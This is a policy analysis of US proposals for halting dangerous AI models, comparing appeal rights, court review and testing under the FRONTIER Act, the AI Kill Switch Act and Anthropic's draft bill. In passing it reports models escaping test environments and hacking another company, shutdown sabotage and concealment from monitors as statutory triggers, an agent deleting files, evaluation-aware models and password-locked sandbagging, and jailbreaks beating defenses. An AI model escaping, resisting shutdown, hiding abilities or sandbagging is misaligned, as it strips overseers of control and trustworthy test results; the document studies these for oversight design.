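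Critics of this arrangement also doubt the office could do its work. It would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans, on licences for outside verification organizations, and on which changes to a model or plan require new paperwork. The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. An earlier discussion draft would have given many of these duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for specialists. In an emergency, an understaffed office might miss a dangerous model. It might also harm a developer by misreading a test or failing to check a repair within 14 days.

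The bill's early-warning system has gaps too. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, have to employ such an organization, so a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model would have no outside body with that duty. The Under Secretary can raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so if training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall outside both the emergency power and the exclusivity clause.

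### The sponsors' case and the bill's prospects

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a transparency law. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, risk plans and incident reports but does not mention emergency orders. Obernolte wanted to protect the public from catastrophes while giving developers "clear rules of the road". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass.

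LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of early September. On September 16, ten members from both parties, including Trahan and Obernolte, urged House leaders to advance AI legislation and described recent incidents as "warning shots", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month.

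Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. They welcome it as a serious proposal but consider it the least prescriptive of three leading bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

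A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any AI law will need to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

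## The AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic's draft bill and other proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would create a second emergency power, letting the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a developer to shut down a model. The developer would get an answer to its appeal within a week, but the bill sets no process for lifting the order after the model is repaired. A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published on October 16, would instead require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model.

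### What triggers a shutdown order

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. A covered incident is any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
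- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An order can be issued only after the incident has happened, so a test showing that the hypothetical coding model could break into hospital networks would not justify one.

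Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to two events that summer. The first was the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". In the second, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The bill's text fits neither event well. With Fable 5, the government could argue that a jailbroken model disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context", which the bill lists as an example of a loss of control. Anthropic could answer that Amazon's researchers were testing the model and that it pursued no goal of its own. OpenAI could also rely on the testing exception. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred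 during an internal evaluation" of hacking abilities. The government would reply that a test is no longer structured once the model has broken into another company.

In other cases the definition is very broad, because a loss of control does not have to harm anyone. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files to finish a task sooner might qualify. The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the developer could argue that suspending a few accounts or disabling one capability would have been enough.

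### An answer within seven days

The developer has 48 hours after the order to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary, again acting through CISA's director, has five days to decide, after which an undecided petition counts as refused. The developer will therefore have a decision or a deemed refusal within seven days of the order, even if it files at the deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a missed hearing deadline eventually causes the order to lapse.

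The developer can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of its issue. The bill does not require a petition to the Secretary first, so the developer could sue on day 1, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it might have to wait about 40 days. Filing the petition may delay a suit, because the D.C. Circuit held in *TeleSTAR v. FCC* (1989) that a pending request for reconsideration makes a decision non-final for the party that filed it. The rule on silence limits that delay to five days. The 60 days run from the order, not the refusal, so the petition may not extend the developer's time to sue.

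A ruling could still take a long time. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to deny Anthropic a stay in the spring and more than six months to decide the case.

The bill also omits several things a developer would need in order to use the appeal:

- **Reasons and evidence.** The Secretary must report the determination behind the order to Congress but does not have to give it to the developer. The developer may have to answer within 48 hours a case it has not seen.
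- **A burden of proof.** The bill does not specify who has to prove what in the petition, or how strong the evidence must be. In court, the usual arbitrary-and-capricious review would presumably apply, since the bill does not replace it.
- **An expiry date.** The order stays in force until the Secretary withdraws it or a court sets it aside.
- **Criteria for lifting the order.** The developer has no right to a statement of what it must change, and no procedure for showing that it has done so.

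These gaps make remediation difficult. The coding model's engineers need ten days to build their filter, so they would finish eight days after the petition deadline. The D.C. Circuit would normally consider whether the order was lawful when the Secretary issued it, and a filter built afterwards would not affect that. The developer could still ask the Secretary to lift the order, but the Secretary would have no deadline for replying and no standard to apply.

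The sponsors had reason to keep the procedure short. If a model is copying its own weights to outside servers, officials should not spend the first two days preparing a file for the developer's lawyers. Brendan Steinhauser, a supporter of the bill who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also pointed out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. But an order under this bill could last for years, well beyond the days when speed is needed.

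Two provisions might help a developer indirectly. The developer must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the model did), so it could later rerun the model to test the government's account. CISA must also verify, by audit or inspection if necessary, that the developer has obeyed the order. Inspectors could check a repair on the same visit, although the bill does not direct them to.

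### The cost of defying an order

A developer that keeps its model running while it appeals risks a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, or up to $140 million over the seven days a petition can take. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous calendar year, or about $1.4 million a day.

| Days of defiance | Maximum penalty | Revenue kept by the coding model's developer | Revenue kept by the smallest covered company |
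|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (petition filed at once) | $100 million | $15 million | $7 million |
| 7 (petition filed at the deadline) | $140 million | $21 million | $10 million |
| 60 (last day to sue) | $1.2 billion | $180 million | $82 million |

For most companies, then, obeying first is the only sensible course. The calculation changes for a developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from one system, because its daily revenue would exceed the maximum penalty. The Secretary could ask the attorney general to seek a court order against such a company.

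The Secretary can fine a developer for disobedience only after "reasonable notice and opportunity for a hearing", and must consider the developer's good faith and degree of blame. But the developer would not get a hearing before losing its model.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer can obey the order and sue at the same time. This gives the government a good answer if a developer objects that the penalty is meant to deter it from suing. The developer might base that objection on *Ex parte Young* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not set penalties so severe that companies were afraid to challenge a law's validity.

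### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft is 37 pages long. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it never names the company. The draft's findings section is empty, and several penalties and time limits are still blank or in brackets. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

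The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. To stop one, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to exceed the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

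Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who examine the model. This would change little on questions of law, because the Supreme Court already told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to interpret statutes for themselves. It would change much more on questions of fact and prediction. If Commerce and the developer disagreed about whether a model that broke into 9 of 20 simulated networks endangered real hospitals, the judge would have to decide who was right. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge would only ask whether Commerce had reached its view reasonably.

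This procedure would have given Anthropic most of what it lacked in June. Commerce would have had to set out its evidence in a petition, and Anthropic could have presented its own test results to the judge. Fable 5 would have stayed online while the two sides argued the case, unless the judge immediately ordered otherwise.

The draft may not have protected Anthropic from the order it received. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that the court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If the final text matched Cimino's description, Commerce could bypass the court by sending another is-informed letter.

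### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed to a clause directing the judge to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft has no matching clause on the harm from leaving the model online. The omission may matter less because the judge would have to consider that danger anyway when deciding whether Commerce had proved an imminent risk, but it could still tip a close case in the developer's favor.

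Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. According to Hashim, the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. It could therefore obstruct cases like Florida's against OpenAI.

A more basic problem is that the draft relies on outside evaluators for Commerce's evidence. These evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Mowshowitz added that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A strict court test combined with weak audits could leave Commerce unable to prove a real danger.

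This part of the draft also departs from Anthropic's own policy paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The paper calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. It would let the government block models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm and does not mention imminence in that passage. The paper also warns against overly broad powers.

Cimino promised to revise only one part of the draft, the wording that overrides state laws. He said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the casualty and damage thresholds, which came from California law. He offered to discuss the court procedure further but proposed no change to it. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against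 abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does.

Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted. That is plausible, but it does not settle whether a judge should review a shutdown before it takes effect. Such a review would also protect a smaller developer with less money to survive a shutdown.

### Court approval before an order, or review after it

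Court delays hurt whichever side has to bring the case. If officials can restrict a model without a judge's approval, a harmless model stays offline until its developer wins in court. If officials need approval first, a dangerous model stays online until a judge grants it.

A simple calculation shows when each rule does better. Let *p* be the probability that the model is as dangerous as officials believe, *H* the expected daily harm from leaving a dangerous model online, and *L* the daily loss from shutting down a harmless one. If the court takes *T* days:

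- acting first costs (1 − *p*) × *L* × *T* on average, through mistaken shutdowns;
- waiting for the court costs *p* × *H* × *T* on average, through attacks in the meantime.

Acting first is better when *p* is greater than *L* / (*H* + *L*). For the coding model, *L* is $3 million. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing a $1 billion attack, *H* is $10 million, and officials should act first if they are more than 23% sure the model is dangerous. If the daily chance is 0.1%, *H* falls to $1 million and the threshold rises to 75%. The length of the case cancels out, so a slow court makes both rules more expensive but doesn't change which one is better.

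The calculation omits the losses of customers such as hospitals and measures both deaths and lost subscriptions in money. It also assumes that *p* is the same under both rules, but officials may act on weaker suspicions when they can act alone, and will probably bring better-supported cases when they must convince a judge first. Released weights are a special case because *H* continues after the court rules.

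American safety law uses both rules. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Department must ask a court to stop an imminent danger in a workplace. In a mine, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out immediately, and the operator contests the order afterwards.

Cimino compares Anthropic's procedure to the law on workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because a mistake with an advanced model could be impossible to undo, and he wants officials to take the model down first and argue later. He also points out that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Court approval can therefore be quick if a judge is available at night and will act on the government's evidence alone. The workplace law limits such orders to five days.

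Surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a judge but must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within seven days. If Congress adopted the same rule for AI models, officials could switch off the coding model at once but would have to bring their evidence to a judge within a week. The judge could also hear the developer. If the judge ruled on the seventh day, a mistaken order would cost the developer about $21 million, instead of the $120 million it could lose before reaching a court under the FRONTIER Act. The government would have to prepare its case quickly, but the Kill Switch Act already gives the Secretary only five days to reconsider an order.

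*Freedman v. Maryland* may require the government to go to court over an order against publishing weights or other material that courts regard as speech.

### Blocking a training run

In November, Amodei (2026) went further than Anthropic's draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that the government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The essay sets out principles for legislation, not bill text, so Congress would have to write the detailed rules for any appeal.

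In an appeal against a blocked training run, unlike one against a shutdown, nobody could test the model to find out whether officials were wrong, because it would not exist yet. The two sides would have to argue from the results of smaller models and the developer's safety plan. The developer might also lack a protected interest on which to base a due-process claim.

On the other hand, the government has less reason to act without a hearing. A large training run takes months to prepare, and no customer can misuse the model in the meantime. Officials could require developers to submit their plans in advance and could hear objections before training starts. They would need a faster procedure only if something alarming happened during training. They could then order a pause that preserved the partly trained model, so that the developer could resume if it won its challenge.

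A successful appeal could still come too late to help much. If a developer challenged a 60-day wait and the decision took 40 days, winning would shorten the wait by at most 20 days.

### Contesting coverage under two other bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also sponsored by Moran, would have the Secretary of Commerce designate models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The developer of a designated model could keep selling it but would have seven days to report certain incidents and capabilities, including an ability to speed up serious cyberattacks. The bill provides a hearing before the Secretary imposes a fine of up to $2 million a day, but it has no procedure for disputing or removing a designation.

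General administrative law would fill part of that gap, because the Secretary must designate models by regulation. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and consider comments, so a developer could object before the designation took effect. It could then sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the model later fell behind competing models, the developer could petition the Secretary to amend the regulation. The Secretary would have to answer, but under *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), courts review a refusal to make a new rule very deferentially.

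Developers may have more reason to worry about how the government uses their reports. The bill forbids the government to use them to regulate or penalize the developer, except to respond to "a risk to the national security". A developer that reported a new hacking ability in its model could therefore give the government evidence for an export order against that model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and to hand over code and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill creates no appeal against coverage. Because coverage depends on the number of operations rather than an official's judgment,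 a developer would mostly dispute which computations count, such as failed training runs or later fine-tuning. Taking part is enough to permit release, whatever the test results, so a developer would have no failing result to appeal unless Congress added a passing requirement to the permanent system that the bill tells the department to design.

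## What the present proposals leave out

None of the six measures below gives developers a complete procedure for contesting a restriction. The entries cover only what each measure provides, and the Constitution may require more.

| Measure | Prior notice | Reasons | Evidence | Independent decider | Deadline | Stay | Court | Conditions for lifting | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
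| Executive Order 14409 | None required | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate"; test classified | No: NSA director | None | None | Doubtful until another agency acts | None | None |
| Export letter | None required | No duty to give the facts | No right to it | No: head of BIS hears appeals | "A reasonable time" | At the Under Secretary's discretion | Ultra vires and constitutional claims only | None | None |
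| Supply-chain statutes | § 4713: yes, unless urgent; § 3252: none | Written findings, which officials may withhold | § 4713: as far as security allows; § 3252: no right | No: agency head | § 4713: 30 days to respond, 60 to sue | From a court | Yes | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, unless the risk is too imminent | Yes, in writing | "All information" relied on; silent on secrets | No: Secretary of Commerce | 30 days for a hearing decision | From a court, after a final order | After a final order | Yes; answer within 14 days | None |
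| Kill Switch Act | None | To Congress only | No right to it | No: Secretary of Homeland Security | 5 days; silence means refusal | From a court | Yes, within 60 days | None | None |
| Anthropic's draft | Court petition comes first | In the petition | Government presents it in court | Yes: federal judge | Several still blank | Model normally stays online until the ruling | Before the restriction | Initial limit of 45 days | None reported |

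Officials can often choose among these powers, so if Congress adds protections to one, they may use another. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Its proposal would also require disclosure and court review of every restriction "regardless of the authority used", and it suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. An is-informed letter would then be subject to the same disclosure and review requirements as an emergency order.

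The override would be hard to use. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. A developer would therefore usually need the support of two-thirds of both chambers. The Center's other proposals avoid that problem, but they don't specify who checks the government's test, what the developer may see, or how a repaired model returns to service.

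### How far officials can rely on a test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports mistakes in well-known tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One customer-service test counted an empty answer as a success. Another test, CVE-Bench, measures whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications. Correcting it reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

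Even a correctly scored test can be too small to measure a model's success rate precisely. If the hypothetical coding model breaks into 9 of 20 simulated hospital networks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 66%. With 90 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to between 38% and 52%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and the networks equally difficult.

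A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. A low score on a hacking test could therefore mean that the model recognized the test and held back.

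Developers' tests of their own safeguards can be much too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and similar tricks, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Officials therefore have good reason to test a developer's filter themselves before accepting its figures. Anthropic's 99% figure for its June repair, for example, was for the technique in Amazon's report, and a determined attacker would try others.

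### An independent reviewer who can rerun the test

An outside expert with the model, the test log and enough computing power could find many of these mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes such a role under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the government to catch errors. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

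The Federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money. It considers both manageable because these centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. The centers also don't depend on funding from the developers they would assess.

However, they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A developer in a dispute like Anthropic's would hardly regard a Pentagon contractor as neutral. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluations every 180 days, as Rijo reports, but it has the opposite problem because the developer could pay the evaluator.

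An antitrust case against Microsoft offers a way to balance the two interests. The 2002 judgment created a technical committee of three software experts to help enforce its terms. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee could inspect Microsoft's source code under a duty of confidentiality. A similar panel for AI would need members with security clearances who were ready before a dispute began.

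Federal judges may appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but expert panels can be slow. In the lawsuits over silicone breast implants, a judge set up a panel of four scientists in 1996, and it reported in late 1998. Repeating 20 attempts to break into a simulated network is a much smaller job than assessing the large body of medical research that panel faced, and the order can stay in force while the experts do it.

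The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains part of this remedy. Section 5 lets the Under Secretary for AI Security order an extra outside assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But only officials can ask for one, and only for the very largest developers. Congress could let any developer under an emergency order demand the same check.

A second test would show whether a result was repeatable, but experts might still disagree about its importance. For instance, the Cato Institute (2026) noted that Katie Moussouris thought the information Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. A panel should therefore report separately on what the model did and how much that would help an attacker. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

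### Answering a secret test result

Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, describing the NSA's test as "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". Criminal courts face a similar problem. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary, or with an admission of the facts it would tend to prove. When the defendant wants to use secret material at trial, a replacement must leave the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defense.

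For the coding model, a summary might state that testers ran version 3 with its safeguards off, gave it a password and allowed 50 attempts per network. The developer's engineers could dispute any of these details without seeing the test questions.

The Act also lets a judge dismiss the charges or decide the disputed point against the government if the judge rejects the proposed summary and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the material. Congress would have to change this rule for AI, because copying it could put a dangerous model back online. A judge could instead disregard the secret test and give officials, say, ten days to repeat it with methods they can disclose. But if the real evidence came from an informant, there might be no other test to run.

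Congress could also borrow the idea of outside advisers from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only from the government. Since 2015, the court has kept a list of at least five advisers who are eligible for security clearances. Judges are generally supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and they can also appoint someone to provide technical expertise. The adviser can see secret material that the judge considers relevant.

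A technical adviser could read a test log better than most lawyers, including Britain's special advocates. But the adviser assists the court rather than the developer, and could not discuss secret details with the developer's engineers. The engineers could partly solve this by listing every setup error they could think of before the adviser opened the log. The adviser would then check for each one without disclosing secrets to the engineers.

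Officials have good reason to worry that a developer would use disclosed material to beat the next test. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide particular knowledge unless a prompt contained a password. The models also hid that knowledge on test questions they had not been trained on. A dishonest developer could use the same method to make a model look harmless.

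That experiment also suggests that keeping the questions secret gives limited protection, because a developer that knows only the subject of the test might succeed anyway. Testers can look for hidden abilities by training the model themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that training on a few good examples often restored an ability a model had learned to conceal. The best compromise is probably to keep current questions secret, replace them regularly, and always disclose the test's setup and scoring rule.

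### A retest by a fixed date

When a developer under an emergency order says it has repaired its model, the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce 14 days to answer but doesn't require anyone to test the repair. In routine assessments, once the developer describes its corrective actions, the outside organization must give a signed opinion within seven days on whether they are adequate. Congress could extend that requirement to emergency orders, with the same deadline.

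Drug regulation offers an older precedent. The Food and Drug Administration can impose a "clinical hold" to stop a trial it considers unsafe. If the sponsor asks in writing for the hold to end and answers the agency's concerns, the agency must decide within 30 days and give written reasons. The hold stays in place in the meantime, so a late decision doesn't expose patients to the drug.

An order against a model would also have to state the pass mark and the number of attempts. Suppose a filter must stop at least 99% of attacks. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none gets through, they can be about 95% confident that the filter passes, because a filter that let through 1% of attacks would stop all 300 only about 5% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives testers reason not to rely on a fixed set of attacks alone. They could also give experts several days to try to break the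 new filter in any way they can.

Developers should not get unlimited retests. Suppose the danger threshold is 9 successes in 20 attempts and a model's true success rate is 55%. The model would score below the threshold by luck in about 13% of tests. If the developer could repeat the test five times and keep the lowest score, the chance would rise to about 50%. Testers can prevent this by pooling all results for an unchanged model.

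The FRONTIER Act's new office may not have enough staff to meet a short deadline. If an order lapsed whenever testers fell behind, a dangerous model could be released because of a staff shortage. After a missed deadline, the government could instead be required to justify the delay to a judge within three days, or the outside panel's result could stand until officials finished their own test.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would not authorize the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Without them, each judge would have to decide anew what is safe enough, and a developer could not know in advance whether its fixes would be enough.

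### Interim measures short of a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act usefully lists alternatives to a shutdown that officials would have to consider. These include requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move important operations to a backup system or an earlier version. Officials would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Congress could add the requirement, found in the supply-chain statutes, that officials first rule out less intrusive measures.

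The earlier comparison of mistaken shutdowns with attacks shows how much a middle option could matter. Suppose again that a dangerous coding model causes $10 million of expected harm a day, and that shutting down a harmless one costs $3 million a day. A filter on hacking requests stops 90% of the harm and costs the developer $600,000 a day in lost business. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected daily costs in millions of dollars are:

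- no restriction: 10*p*
- filter: 1*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)
- shutdown: 3(1 − *p*)

The filter is the best choice when *p* is between about 6% and 71%. If it stops only half the harm, the range narrows to between 11% and 32%. A milder measure is therefore most useful when officials are uncertain about the model but fairly confident that the filter works.

Sometimes officials can't wait for anyone to build a filter. A filter on customers' requests would do little against a model that is already attacking other computers on its own, as in the OpenAI incident behind the Kill Switch Act. Limiting access to vetted customers would also fail if an attacker had broken into one customer's systems. In those cases, officials should be able to order a shutdown first and explain within, say, 72 hours why nothing milder would work.

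Stolen weights require a different response. If an attacker is still copying them, officials may need to disconnect the developer's servers within minutes. Once the attacker has a complete copy, shutting down the developer's public service does not take that copy away, and it may also deprive hospitals and software companies of a tool for finding their own security weaknesses. The government would still have reason to secure the remaining systems and stop the developer from releasing a more capable version.

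Procedure also takes time from the people handling the emergency. An analyst tracing an attack cannot also prepare a summary for the developer's lawyers. Congress could reduce this burden by starting the disclosure deadline two or three days after the order and giving the paperwork to a separate team. The developer would lose those days of revenue even if the order turned out to be wrong.

### Customers and small developers

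A customer can lose a model it depends on and have no official role in the dispute. Legion LegalTech brought its own suit but never got a ruling. Microsoft supported Anthropic's California lawsuit only by filing a brief as a non-party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify users of a shutdown where practicable, but would let only the developer petition against the shutdown.

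The new bills might even weaken customers' position in court. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal orders that raised the price of milk. Congress had created a review procedure for milk handlers, and the Court inferred that Congress had meant to exclude consumers. The government could make the same argument about a bill that gives a hearing only to developers. Congress could prevent that inference by stating that customers may also sue.

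An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can bind cloud companies too, but the bill gives them no hearing of their own. They also cannot dispute the validity of a final order when the government sues to collect a penalty.

Customers often need an exception for themselves more than a ruling on the whole order. Under American sanctions rules, anyone with an interest in a forbidden transaction can ask the Treasury for a licence to complete it. A hospital could similarly ask to keep using a restricted model on its own network while the dispute continued. Thousands of requests could overwhelm the officials handling the emergency, and a hostile government could apply through a front company. Hospitals might therefore apply as a group through a trade association, on condition that the order stayed in force for everyone else until officials replied.

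Small developers may fall outside the new procedures. The Commerce Department can send an export letter about a model too small for the FRONTIER Act to cover. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Congress can reasonably spare small companies the cost of audits and reports and still give them a hearing if the government restricts their models.

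Developers also need to see the rules. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, Stan reports. The Federation of American Scientists has a narrower proposal. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive models early, based on what these organizations do. A foreign intelligence service could use the criteria to make a front company look eligible, so officials would still have to vet applicants in private.

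Small developers may not be able to afford a challenge even if the law allows one. The Equal Access to Justice Act makes the government pay the legal fees of small companies that defeat it in court, unless the government's position was substantially justified. A company generally qualifies only if it has at most 500 employees and a net worth of at most $7 million. A startup that had just raised $50 million to train a model would probably be over the net-worth limit, even if it had already committed most of the money to computing. Congress could raise the limit for challenges to AI restrictions. That would cost taxpayers money and might encourage weak suits, though developers would still pay for most of those themselves because the Act covers only companies that win.
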